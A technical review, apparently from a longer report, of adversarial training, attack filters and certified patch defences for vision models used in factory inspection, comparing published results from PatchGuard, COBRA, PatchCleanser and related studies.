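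Accuracy on clean images did not fall. Rao and colleagues suggest that images with a bold patch differ so much from unaltered ones that learning to classify them doesn't affect how the model classifies unaltered images. But in earlier work by Wu and colleagues, occlusion training lowered clean accuracy on road signs by 3 to 6 points, so a factory should measure the effect on its own clean images.

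The study also shows that a weak test attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. One model was trained on object photographs with patches at random positions, each optimised for 25 steps. Its error rate was 16.7 percent when the test attack also used 25 steps, 18.1 percent at 100 steps and 57.2 percent at 1,000 steps. A supplier with time and a good copy of the model could easily run 1,000 steps.

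### What newer work confirms and what it breaks

Both teams designed their methods for classifiers. An object detector may have to find a dozen objects in one image, and optimising a patch for each is slow. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended patch training to detectors and combined it with all-pixel training. During training, each object has a 50 percent chance of receiving a patch at a random position. The method divides the patch into 64 cells and keeps the half where changes affect the loss most. It also adds a faint change of up to 4 steps to every pixel in the image.

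The detector was trained on general photographs and tested on how well it found people. One of the three attacks used a patch. The other two used clothing mostly covered in adversarial patterns, rendered on a 3D model of a person. The attackers had full knowledge of the defended detector. The figures are average precision in percent.

| Training | Patch | Repeating clothing pattern | Camouflage clothing |
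|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| All-pixel changes only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches and all-pixel changes | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| The same, keeping the most sensitive cells | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Part of the paper gives 63.3 instead of 60.2 for the full method. Precision on unattacked photographs was 95.4 percent, compared with 96.2 percent for the ordinary detector. Ten other defences, most of which look for a patch and mask or filter it, reached at most 64 percent against the patch and at most 6 percent against the clothing.

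These results confirm that adversarial training can help a model resist bold physical patterns, but they reverse the earlier ranking. All-pixel training helped, while training on patches alone had no effect, even against a patch. The cause is unclear, though it may be that detection is a different task or that Li and colleagues used weaker patches, which could change a pixel by at most 64 steps and received only one small update at a time. A factory can't assume that the 2019 ranking will hold for its own model.

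Training on larger patches to cover more of the part can lower precision. When Li and colleagues doubled the training patch's width and height, precision fell from 78 to 63 percent against the patch attack and from 51 to 25 percent against the repeating clothing pattern. They suspect that large patches obscure too much of the object for the model to learn from. The benefit of the full method also depends on the detector. With FCOS, another detector design, it raised precision against the patch attack only from 53.9 to 58.0 percent.

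The physical evidence consists of four videos of people wearing the adversarial clothing, indoors and outdoors. The adversarially trained detector found the people in most frames and the ordinary detector often missed them, but Li and colleagues give no counts. The videos came from the researchers who invented the clothing attacks in 2022 and 2023, so nobody had optimised the garments against the new defence.

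Bayer and colleagues studied what happens when attacker and defender keep responding to each other. They optimised a patch to hide people from YOLOv10, a recent version of the YOLO detector, then retrained the detector on images containing that patch. They next optimised a new patch against the retrained detector, and continued in this way for five rounds. The experiment was entirely digital, and the attacker had full access to the detector in every round.

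Retraining helped against the original patch, but later patches defeated the retrained detectors. When each round added one patch and dropped the old ones, new patches cut average precision by up to 0.16, from a baseline of 0.52 with plain grey patches in the scene. With three patches per round, a detector resisted the latest patches but became less resistant to those from the previous round. Keeping every earlier patch in the training data largely prevented this. Precision on unattacked images stayed at 0.58 to 0.59. Bayer and colleagues also found that patches from later rounds worked better against other detectors, and they conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

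This only partly undermines the earlier work, because Bayer and colleagues trained each detector on a fixed stock of patches, with at most three new ones per round, while the other methods keep generating new attacks as the model changes. A detector can learn to recognise a few particular patches without becoming robust to patches in general. A factory that only computes a handful of patches and adds them to its training data may therefore still be vulnerable to others.

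### Training on difficult viewpoints

The attacker's choice can also be a camera position. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, built a learned 3D representation of each training object, from which a computer can render the object from any direction. The inner attack then searches for viewpoints at which the classifier does badly:

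$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\max_{p(v_i)}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{v_i\sim p}\big[L(f_\theta(\mathcal{R}(v_i)),y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p(v_i))\Big)$$

Six numbers, v_i, describe the camera's rotation and position relative to object i, and R(v_i) is the rendered image. The attack finds a distribution of bad viewpoints, p(v_i), rather than a single worst one. The entropy term H, with weight λ, favours a wider distribution so that the classifier learns from many bad viewpoints instead of memorising one.

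The team used 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 categories and kept a tenth for testing. At the viewpoints the team's attack found, an ordinary classifier named 9.0 percent of the objects correctly. Adding images from random viewpoints to the training data raised this to 33.5 percent, and viewpoint training raised it to 59.6 percent. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed (85.6 and 85.7 percent).

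Gains on real footage were much smaller. Accuracy on five kinds of object rose by 0.5 points (shoes) to 5.5 points (cameras). The ordinary classifier already recognised 97.7 percent of the mugs, so this footage probably contained few of the worst angles. In an inspection station, the fixture keeps most parts at familiar angles, so viewpoint training makes the most sense where parts arrive loose or a robot arm moves the camera.

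### When the attack is of a different kind

A model that resists one kind of attack may have no resistance to another. Wu and colleagues also tested their occlusion-trained face classifiers against small changes to every pixel. At a budget of 2 steps, the classifiers recognised between 33 and 41 percent of faces, compared with 44 percent for the undefended classifier. At 4 steps they recognised at most 3.4 percent, and at 8 steps none. Training against all-pixel changes kept accuracy at 74 percent at 8 steps. Occlusion training did help somewhat on road signs, where accuracy at 8 steps was 39 to 47 percent, compared with 25 percent without it.

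An attacker who can't reach the image file can't make these exact changes. However, a projector, a transparent film over the lens or a tinted varnish can faintly alter a large part of the image, which a rectangular patch models poorly. Irshad and colleagues, who disguised an attack as wear and tear, also tried simulated laser beams, shadows and reflected light on the same undefended sign classifiers. On one set of signs, these attacks succeeded 70, 81 and 87 percent of the time, respectively. A factory can't assume that patch training covers all of these attacks.

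*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (Lo and Patel, 2020) measured how protection carries over between four kinds of attack on a model that recognises human actions in video clips. The attacks were small changes to all pixels, an adversarial rectangle, an adversarial border around the frame, and changes to 100 scattered pixels per frame, which could take any value. The table gives accuracy in percent.

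| Attack in training | No attack | All pixels | Rectangle | Border | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| All pixels | 78.6 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 67.1 |
| Rectangle | 82.6 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 |
| Border | 84.6 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Scattered pixels | 83.5 | 36.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 69.5 |

Training against changes to all pixels also protected against changes to scattered pixels, and vice versa, but neither gave hardly any protection against the rectangle or the border. Training against the rectangle also protected against the border, but not the reverse. The rectangle's position varied in these videos while the border's stayed fixed, which fits the poor results that Rao and colleagues had with fixed patches. A factory that can train on only one kind of sticker attack should vary the sticker's position during training.

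The obvious remedy is to train on several kinds of attack at once. Lo and Patel compared two simple ways of doing this, using all-pixel changes and rectangles. Adding the losses from both attacks gave 38 percent accuracy against all-pixel changes and 51 percent against rectangles, but accuracy on unattacked clips fell from 89 to 69 percent. Training only on whichever attack did more damage to each clip gave 33 percent against all-pixel changes, 31 percent against rectangles and 73 percent on unattacked clips.

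They attribute the loss to batch normalisation, a step inside the network that rescales features using averages from the training data. Clean, faintly altered and patched images have different averages, so a single set fits none of them well. Their method, MultiBN, keeps three sets and uses a small extra network to choose between them for each clip. Its accuracy was 74 percent on unattacked clips, 45 percent against all-pixel changes, 59 percent against rectangles and 44 percent against borders, which it had not been trained on. It classified only 35 percent of clips correctly under all four attacks, compared with 17 percent for the better of the simple methods.

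Losing 15 points of clean accuracy would be unacceptable on most production lines. The main attacks also used only five steps, which is few given how much the 1,000-step attack changed Rao and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues' combination of patches and faint changes is more encouraging, because it protected against clothing patterns absent from its training and reduced clean precision only slightly. Even so, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that no single defence covers every attack. A factory should start from its threat model and train on the attacks its likely attackers could carry out.

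### The cost of training

Each step of a PGD attack takes one forward pass through the model to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, the same as an ordinary weight update. Running a K-step attack on every image therefore multiplies training compute by roughly K + 1, or 8 for a 7-step attack and 51 for the 50-step attack in the face table above.

Attacking only some of the images reduces the computation needed. Rao and colleagues attacked half of each batch for 25 steps, which takes about 13.5 times as much computation as ordinary training. Testing four directions after every step adds four forward passes, which raises the total to about 30 times if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass.

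Searching for the best position can take even more computation. On a face image of 224 × 224 pixels, Wu and colleagues moved their grey rectangle five pixels at a time, which gives nearly 2,000 positions to test. Their faster version used the gradient to pick 30 promising positions and tested only those.

When computing time is limited, it may be better to use it on optimizing the pattern than on searching for the best position. When Rao and colleagues allowed every method 50 forward passes per attack, random positions gave the lowest error on object photographs, at 36 percent compared with 57 percent for the full position search. On road signs, searching in one random direction, which needs less computation than the full search, gave the lowest error, at 10 percent compared with 20 percent for random positions.

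Li and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation with a method called FreeAT. A single backward pass can supply the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so each pass improves both the model and the attack. The training uses each batch of images eight times in a row, which lets the attack build up, and makes one eighth as many passes through the dataset. Li and colleagues describe the total computation as comparable to ordinary training. Training their main detector on eight graphics cards took 44 hours, compared with 34 hours for a similar method that used only all-pixel changes.

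That figure excludes the adversarial training that the method's starting network has already had on a large general image collection. Li and colleagues say that detectors need this step to train successfully. Networks prepared this way exist for common designs like ResNet-50 but not for the YOLO family, which is why the team did not test YOLO. A factory that uses a YOLO detector would have to train the starting network itself or switch to another design.

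The extra training time recurs whenever the factory retrains the model for a new product or defect type. Inspection takes no longer, because an adversarially trained model of the same design needs the same amount of computation per image. MultiBN is an exception, since its extra network has to run on every input.

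## Adversarial training on inspection images

To train a model against attacks that get defective parts through inspection, a factory needs images of defective parts. An anomaly detector's training images usually include none. The factory could still alter images of good parts to raise their anomaly scores, then train the detector to score them low again, but that only prepares the detector for an attacker who wants good parts rejected.

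Researchers create artificial defects for training by digitally damaging images of good parts. Two detectors trained this way, PatchGuard and COBRA, keep much of their accuracy under digital attacks that make ordinary detectors perform worse than guessing. It is unknown how well they would resist physical attacks, such as a pattern printed on a part or scratched into it.

### How PatchGuard creates its own defects

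*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) starts with an image of a good part and tries to locate the part in it. It runs the image through a standard classifier and uses Grad-CAM to map the pixels that most influence the classifier's output. It repeats this on three lightly altered copies, for example with changed colours or a little noise, and multiplies the four maps together. Only areas that matter in all four stand out, and these usually lie on the part, not the background.

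The computer then picks a random point in that area and places a rectangle over it. The rectangle's sides are 5 to 30 percent of the image's width and height, and it can tilt by up to 45 degrees. Strong distortions such as warping or heavy noise change only the pixels inside the rectangle. Because the computer placed the damage, the exact locations of the defective pixels are already known, and nobody has to mark them by hand.

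A vision transformer learns from the good images and the damaged copies. It divides each image of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 square tiles and gives every tile an anomaly score. In training, a tile counts as defective if more than 5 percent of its pixels are damaged. The score for the whole image is the average of the five highest tile scores, so a small defect can get a part rejected. The low resolution could be a problem in a factory, because shrinking a photograph from 2,000 pixels wide to 224 reduces a scratch two pixels wide to about a fifth of a pixel.

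Adversarial training uses the same inner attack and outer correction as in the previous section. A ten-step PGD attack changes each pixel by up to 8 intensity levels to make the tile scores wrong. The attack targets both good and damaged images, and the model trains on the attacked and unattacked versions.

Nafez and colleagues also change how the transformer combines information. Each tile draws on the other tiles with weights that add up to 1, and they penalise the model when a tile relies on only a few others:

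$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{\alpha}{\sum A\cdot \mathbb{1}(A \le 1/256)}$$

L_CE is the loss for wrong tile scores, each A is a weight, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum includes only weights of at most 1/256, the value each would have if all tiles counted equally. The penalty falls as these small weights grow.

The mathematical case for the penalty is weak. It derives an upper limit on how much an attacker has to change the image, and raising an upper limit doesn't prove that the attacker has to change more. The experimental evidence is better. The experiments used MVTec AD, a public set of more than 5,000 inspection images covering 15 kinds of object and surface. The penalty raised AUROC under attack from 60.7 to 71.1 percent and lowered it by 1.2 points on clean images.

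### Clean and attacked scores on MVTec AD

The table gives image-level AUROC in percent on MVTec AD. The attacker knew each detector completely, could change every pixel by up to 8 steps, and used 1,000 rounds of PGD.

| Detector | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 3.9 |
| PatchCore with adversarial training | 92.3 | 14.3 |
| GLASS | 99.9 | 6.7 |
| GLASS with adversarial training | 84.2 | 26.7 |
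| PatchGuard without adversarial training | 94.7 | 12.9 |
| PatchGuard | 88.1 | 71.1 |

"PatchCore with adversarial training" involves less adversarial training than the name suggests. PatchCore compares images using features from a pretrained network, and Nafez and colleagues replaced that network with an adversarially trained one. They also tried adding attacked images of good parts to PatchCore's memory bank, which didn't help. Neither change exposed the detector to attacked images of defective parts.

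GLASS creates artificial defects in training, yet it reached only 26.7 percent under attack, so artificial defects are not sufficient on their own. The choice of network also seems to matter. Replacing PatchGuard's transformer with ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, left the clean score at 88.1 percent but lowered the attacked score to 27.6 percent. The convolutional network may not fully explain this drop, because that version scored each tile separately, without the rest of the image as context.

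PatchGuard did about as well on other inspection datasets. It scored 85.4 percent on clean images and 68.6 percent on attacked images of metal parts, and 88.5 and 74.3 percent on a dataset that includes circuit boards. But its weak performance on clean images is a serious drawback. On MVTec AD, PatchGuard gives a random good part a higher anomaly score than a random defective one in 11.9 percent of pairs, compared with 0.9 percent for PatchCore.

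The scores behind this average also vary widely between products. PatchGuard scored 100 percent on clean images of toothbrushes and 90.6 percent under attack. On metal nuts, its score fell from 88.8 to 54.4 percent, and on screws it scored only 55.4 percent even without an attack. A factory therefore has to measure these scores on its own parts.

### Why attacked scores fall below 50 percent

PatchCore's 3.9 percent looks impossibly bad, since guessing would score 50. It comes from the way researchers test anomaly detectors, which is to attack the good images as well as the defective ones. Each round of the attack changes the image x by

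$$x_{t+1} = x_t + y\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla S(x_t))$$

where S is the anomaly score and α is now the size of one step. For good images y is +1, which pushes the score up, and for defective images it is −1, which pushes the score down. A strong attack can reverse the order of the two groups. With PatchCore, the good image ended up with the higher score in about 96 percent of pairs.

An attacker who wants defective parts accepted has no reason to tamper with good ones. The invented scores below show how much this matters, assuming the attack moves each score by 0.28.

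| Test | Scores of good parts | Scores of defective parts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 100% |
| All parts attacked | 0.48, 0.58, 0.68 | 0.22, 0.32, 0.42 | 0% |
| Only defective parts attacked | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.22, 0.32, 0.42 | 67% |

If an attacker altered only the defective parts, AUROC should usually fall between the reported clean and attacked figures. That range is 71.1 to 88.1 percent for PatchGuard. For PatchCore it is 3.9 to 99.1 percent, which is too wide to be of much use to a factory.

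A higher AUROC doesn't necessarily mean fewer escapes, either. If the station in the example rejects every part that scores 0.45 or more, all three defective parts get through in both attacks, even though the AUROC is 0 percent under one and 67 percent under the other. A factory needs to know how many defective parts fall below its existing threshold when only those parts are attacked. Neither the PatchGuard nor the COBRA paper reports this.

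PatchGuard also may not have faced the most suitable attack. Its AUROC for capsules was 71.8 percent on clean images and 79.6 percent under attack, and an effective attack should not improve a detector. One possible reason is that some of the attacks Nafez and colleagues describe are designed to make damaged tiles look normal and normal tiles look damaged in the same image. On a defective part, the second change can raise the image's anomaly score, which is the opposite of what an evader wants. The team reports that PatchGuard also resisted an attack that left the normal tiles alone, but gives no figures. Across the six attacks with reported figures, its AUROC on MVTec AD ranged from 69.2 to 74.8 percent.

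### COBRA and the choice of artificial defects

COBRA, the detector introduced in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, also learns from artificial defects, but it makes them by applying at least two strong distortions in random order to an image of a good part. The distortions include shuffling the quarters of the image, blurring it heavily, and pasting a piece of it somewhere else. Because some results might still look like good parts, COBRA fits a statistical model to the features of the good images and keeps a distorted image only if it is less typical than about 95 percent of the good ones. Otherwise it tries new distortions.

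The detector uses contrastive learning, in which a network turns each image into a list of numbers and learns which lists should be similar. The usual method pulls together two lightly altered copies of the same image and pushes all other images apart. For anomaly detection this has an unwanted effect, because it also pushes good parts away from other good parts. COBRA counters it by putting extra weight on separating each image from its own distorted version. For one pair of copies, x₁ and x₂, the loss is

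$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s(x_1,x_2)/\tau}-e^{s(x_1,\tilde{x})/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(x_1,x_k)/\tau}}$$

Here, s measures how similar the network considers two images, x̃ is the heavily distorted version, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. The sum in the denominator covers the matching copy and the other images in the batch. The loss falls when x₁ is close to x₂ and far from x̃. During training, an attack changes the images to maximize this loss, and the network learns to keep the groups apart despite these changes. A second loss trains it to classify images as good or distorted.

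To inspect a new part, COBRA finds the most similar good image in its training set. The less similar that image is, the higher the anomaly score.

On MVTec AD, COBRA reached an AUROC of 89.1 percent on clean images and 75.1 percent under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 2 steps. Under attacks of up to 8 steps, COBRA fell to 34.2 percent, while PatchGuard reached 71.1 percent. This comparison is somewhat unfair to COBRA, which had trained on weaker attacks, while PatchGuard had trained at 8 steps. A version of PatchGuard trained and tested at 2 steps reached 90.1 percent on clean images and 80.3 percent under attack.

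COBRA's results contain an oddity like PatchGuard's. COBRA's AUROC on carpet was 60.7 percent without an attack and 84.9 percent with one, so the attack was evidently ineffective there.

The most useful experiment for a factory compared different kinds of artificial defect while keeping the rest of COBRA unchanged. The scores are again AUROC in percent on MVTec AD, under an attack of up to 2 steps per pixel.

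| Artificial defects used in training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 10.8 |
| Whole image rotated | 61.4 | 12.9 |
| Images from a large image generator | 68.6 | 36.4 |
| A piece of the image cut and pasted elsewhere | 86.2 | 70.8 |
| COBRA's filtered mix of distortions | 89.1 | 75.1 |

Adversarial training without artificial defects was almost useless, and rotating the whole image barely helped. Cutting out a piece of the image and pasting it elsewhere, which takes very little computation, gave most of the benefit. It did better than COBRA's mix without the filter, which scored 76.0 percent on clean images and 68.2 percent on attacked images. This is probably because real defects on these products are mostly local changes to an otherwise normal surface, and a pasted piece resembles them more than a rotated image does.

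The PatchGuard experiments are partly consistent with this. PatchGuard scored 88.1 percent on clean images and 71.1 percent on attacked ones when trained with its own distortions, but 79.1 and 60.3 percent when trained with pasted pieces instead. A factory could start with cut-and-paste defects and then try distortions that look more like its own scratches, dents or missing solder. Any real defects it has kept should also help, although neither team tested that.

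Adversarial training increased COBRA's training time on MVTec AD from 9 to 95 hours. It also lowered the clean score by about 6 points, from 95.2 percent. At a threshold that catches 95 percent of defects, the detector would reject 18.5 percent of good images. Inspection takes about 4 milliseconds per image on a graphics card, similar to the other detectors in the comparison.

A factory could keep an ordinary detector such as PatchCore, run PatchGuard alongside it, and reject a part if either one flags it. PatchCore would catch most ordinary defects, and an attacker would have to fool both detectors. This would add false rejects, and nobody appears to have tested the combination.

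### Models that learn from real defects

Defect detectors and classifiers train on labelled images of real defects, so they don't need artificial ones. But the studies of adversarial training for these models on factory images are less informative than the work on anomaly detectors.

García, García and colleagues, in *Improving Robustness of Defect Detection models using Adversarial-based Data Augmentation*, used 5,000 images of defective laser welds on common rails, the pipes that distribute high-pressure fuel in an engine. They first trained YOLOv8, another version of the YOLO detector. They then selected training images that were already difficult for the detector, leaving out extreme cases, and attacked copies of them until it no longer reported the defects. They retrained the detector with these copies added. In one version, they also added random noise to the copies to imitate sensor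 noise and changes in light.

The metric was mAP50, an average precision score with a maximum of 1. It counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

| Training method | mAP50 on unaltered test images |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.81 |
| Ordinary augmentation, such as flips and rotations | 0.84 |
| Adversarial training | 0.82 |
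| Adversarial training with added noise | 0.86 |

Adversarial training alone did worse than ordinary augmentation, but combining it with noise produced the best score. The study doesn't show that this combination makes a detector robust. No version was trained with noise alone, so the noise could be responsible for most of the gain. All the images show defective welds, so the study doesn't measure how many good welds the detector would reject.

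García and colleagues tested the finished detectors on corrupted images at five levels of severity, but not against adversarial attacks. When added to ordinary augmentation, adversarial training raised mAP50 by at most 0.01 at any level, and the noise added another 0.01 to 0.03. These differences are small, given that the detectors scored 0.01 higher on mildly corrupted images than on the originals. At the highest severity, the best detector scored 0.37, and the one trained with only ordinary augmentation scored 0.35.

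Resistance to image corruption is useful even without an attacker. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, report that a classifier of steel surface defects was 99.3 percent accurate on clean images, 87.8 percent after mild synthetic degradation, and less than 40 percent after stronger degradation. But an attacker searches for a model's weaknesses, so a detector that copes with blur and noise can still be easy to attack.

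*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* describes attacks on a classifier that inspects the upper part of soothers (babies' pacifiers) made by Philips. The classifier was 93 to 98 percent accurate before the attacks, and three of the four digital attacks reduced its accuracy to less than 30 percent. Three filters that simplify or smooth the image restored accuracy to 98 percent against one of these, DeepFool. The paper says that all the defences failed against the other two, PGD and a simpler relative called FGSM. Yet it concludes that adversarial training, which it lists among the defences tested, was the best defence.

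The contradiction probably comes from two meanings of "defences". For details, the soother study cites *Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022). That paper uses "defense algorithms" to mean four filters applied to an image before classification, and treats adversarial training as a separate method. The most sensible reading is that the filters failed against FGSM and PGD and adversarial training did better.

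It is unclear how much better adversarial training did on soothers, because the text of the soother study gives no accuracy for it. The 2022 paper can't supply one because it tested different products, decorative shaver caps and printed Philips logos. On those two image sets, Anastasiou and colleagues found that adversarial training did better on average than the filters, but concluded that no single defence dealt adequately with the whole range of attacks.

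Even this result is weaker than it sounds. The team used the original classifier to create attacked images and trained a second classifier on them, but doesn't describe a new attack designed against the second. Bayer and colleagues' experiments with retrained person detectors showed how much difference a new attack can make. The paper also reports only accuracy, and a classifier that labeled every logo good would be right 76 percent of the time.

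The attacks were also very strong. PGD could change each pixel by up to 30 percent of the brightness range, or about 77 steps out of 255, and FGSM could change it by up to the full range. If the soother tests used similar settings, it is not surprising that mild smoothing filters failed against them.

The attacker in the Philips work alters images inside the inspection camera or the factory's servers, which is a matter for ordinary computer security. The team also attacked the images after preprocessing, which for the logos turned each pixel black or white depending on its brightness. A faint mark on a real product would have to survive this conversion to affect the classifier, and most probably wouldn't.

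### What these results say about a real part

No one appears to have published a study that involved printing, painting or scratching a pattern onto a real manufactured part, photographing it at an inspection station and counting the missed defects. The closest physical tests are those described earlier, on road signs, a robot's gripper and a factory fan. For now, a factory has to judge how well the digital results apply to its own parts.

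They show that good performance on ordinary defects is no evidence of robustness, and that adversarial training of an anomaly detector works only when the training data includes real or artificial defects. Defending against physical attacks should also require defects in training, because the detector still has to recognise a defective part after someone has altered it.

The scores apply most directly to faint interference. If a projector or a thin film over the lens changes no pixel by more than 8 steps, the digital attacker could have chosen the same image, so a strong digital attack should do at least as much damage. Adversarial training is therefore reasonable to use alongside controlled lighting, which can reduce outside light to a level the model has trained for.

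A printed pattern can far exceed that limit. Ink that absorbs three quarters of the light from a bright surface would lower a pixel's value from 200 to 50, a change of 150 steps, so PatchGuard's 71.1 percent doesn't predict its performance against printed patterns. The previous section's results on faces and people don't settle the question, because they conflict on whether all-pixel training helps against patches.

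In other ways, the digital tests are harder on the model than a physical attack would be. The digital attacker can adjust every pixel exactly, including the background, and computes a new pattern for each image. A supplier can change only the part, usually without full knowledge of the model. COBRA's AUROC on MVTec AD was 83.4 percent against attackers with no access to the model's internals and 75.1 percent against PGD with full knowledge, both at 2 steps.

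PatchGuard may also be more likely than other anomaly detectors to flag visible patterns, because it learns to flag distorted rectangles on the surface of a part, and a sticker may look similar. This might make printed attacks on PatchGuard quite difficult, but that is a guess until someone tries to design one.

Scratches are even harder to judge from digital tests, because their appearance changes with the lighting and the angle of the part, which a fixed pattern added to an image file doesn't reproduce. A factory worried about deliberate scratches or engraving would learn more from altering a few dozen scrap parts and photographing them in its own station than from another digital benchmark.

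## Checking suspicious images and parts before release

After photographing a part, a station can still look for signs of an attack before releasing it. Software can search the images for tampering, hide areas of them, redraw them or compare the results of two models. A second instrument or a person can also examine the part itself.

Much of the research on these checks is aimed at driverless cars, where software must recover the right answer from an attacked image. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) point out in *PatchCleanser* that a defence that only raises an alarm is a problem where no human can take over. A factory has an easier task because it can put a doubtful part aside. A check should be able to hold a part that the model passed, but never release one that the model rejected. Otherwise an attacker could get a defective part through by fooling the check alone.

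### Filters for attacked images

Two studies of factory products tried to separate attacked images from clean ones. Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (*Machine Beats Machine*, 2022) took 1,194 images of the decorative part of a Philips shaver and attacked some of them with PGD. They described each image in three ways: features from a pretrained network, a count of its grey levels, and a single number for its structural similarity to a plain white picture.

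KMeans, a clustering method that needs no labels, perfectly separated the attacked images from the rest with all three descriptions. DBSCAN, another clustering method, misplaced at most one image when it used the similarity number, but did poorly with the other two descriptions. Two supervised models, trained on labelled examples, performed at about chance level, with an AUROC within about one point of 50 percent.

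The supervised results are hard to believe. KMeans draws a flat boundary between its two groups, and logistic regression, one of the supervised models, can learn any such boundary. With the similarity number, a single cut-off would have been enough. The paper doesn't explain the failure, which seems more likely to come from a mistake in the supervised tests than from a real weakness.

A simpler explanation for the near-perfect clustering is that the changes were evident to the human eye, as Rožanec and colleagues say. They leave open whether the similarity number could reveal a fainter attack, and a small sticker might barely affect it. KMeans always produces the number of clusters it is set to produce, so on a day without attacks it would still split the images in two, perhaps because a lamp had dimmed.

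In *SHIELD-PCB*, Ghosh, Roy and colleagues (2024) combined a filter with adversarial training on images of circuit boards. Their model classifies components by type, such as capacitor or resistor, and does not detect defects. They trained it on images altered with FGSM, an attack that changes every pixel in a single step. The filter was an Isolation Forest, which learns what clean images look like and flags unusual ones. They scored the model only on the images the filter kept.

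The paper reports high scores for most component types, but not how many good images the filter discarded or how many attacked ones it missed. These numbers matter because discarding difficult images makes any model look better. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and a filter removes 200 images, including 90 of the 100 errors. Accuracy rises from 90 percent on all the images to almost 99 percent on those that remain, but the filter has also discarded 110 images that the model had classified correctly. On a production line, someone still has to examine the parts in those images.

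Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks could still beat their system. Neither study tested an attacker who knew about the filter, so a factory should test either design against such an attacker before relying on it.

### Finding patches in noisy images

Some filters look for the adversarial patch itself. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) added ten known patches to everyday photographs from two public collections and trained simple classifiers to tell patched images from clean ones. The best detector was about 99 percent accurate when tested on the same patch it was trained on. On patches not used in training, the best combination was 80 percent accurate on one collection and 77 percent on the other. Random noise in the images lowered its accuracy by another 5 to 6 points.

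In the test on unseen patches, each detector was trained on only one patch, so a factory might get better results by training on many. But the accuracy figures combine missed patches with false alarms, and a filter that misjudges a fifth of all images could hold back many good parts.

Noise also seems to make the patches more effective. ResNet-18, a common classifier, recognised 76 percent of clean images, 30 percent of patched ones, and 2 to 3 percent of those with both a patch and noise. Kumar and Agarwal don't report its accuracy with noise alone, so noise by itself may account for part of the drop. However, their measure of attack success also rose, from 46 to about 78 percent. Camera noise tends to be worst in dim images with high gain, so the strong flash that helps a station exclude outside light should also reduce noise.

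### Voting over masked copies

Software can also cover a patch without knowing where it is. PatchCleanser makes many copies of the image, each with a blank square in a different position, so that at least one square hides the whole patch. It runs the classifier on every copy and accepts the label if all copies get the same one. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds a second square, trying every position in turn. If one of these copies keeps its label wherever the second square goes, PatchCleanser returns that label. If none does, it returns the majority label.

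For some images, Xiang and colleagues can prove that no patch below a certain size will change the result. Let x be a clean image with the correct label y, let f be the classifier, and let x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ be the image with squares i and j blanked out. The guarantee holds if

$$f(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

PatchCleanser then returns y for every version of x with one patch that fits inside a square, whatever the patch shows and wherever it is. When a square hides the patch, the masked copy is the same as it would be without an attack, so its label is y and stays y under every second square. If a copy gets a wrong label, one of the second squares will hide the patch and change the label to y.

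Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which this guarantee holds. The table compares two defences on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, and on German road signs. All figures are percentages, and the researchers measured clean accuracy with the defence running.

| Defence and images | Area of patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ImageNet | 2 | 83.9 | 62.1 |
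| CertMask, ImageNet | 2 | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| PatchCleanser, road signs, ordinary training | 2.4 | 96.1 | 4.8 |
| PatchCleanser, road signs, mask-aware training | 2.4 | 93.7 | 60.0 |

The road-sign results come from *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026). With ordinary training the guarantee almost never held, because one square can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 limit from an 80. So they trained the classifier on signs with two squares already blanked out, favouring squares near the centre. This also raised accuracy against actual patches from 74.6 to 85.7 percent, though the patches were digital and targeted the undefended classifier. With 36 square positions, checking the guarantee takes 666 model runs per image. Ordinary use takes 36 runs when all the copies agree, and more when they don't.

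*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second round with a denser first one, in which six different squares cover every possible patch position. Lyu and colleagues call this much more efficient, but their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies for the result in the table.

CertMask's guarantee also looks weaker. The paper proves that the squares cover the patch, but not that the vote gives the right answer. When the copies disagree, the rule picks a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. If an attacker fooled all but one of the copies in which the patch was still visible, the correct label would appear seven times and lose to the majority. Its 75.5 percent is therefore not directly comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1 percent.

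A small defect is an even harder case than a road sign. If a square completely hides a scratch, the part looks good in that copy, and no training can make the model find the scratch there. PatchCleanser's guarantee can't hold for such a part.

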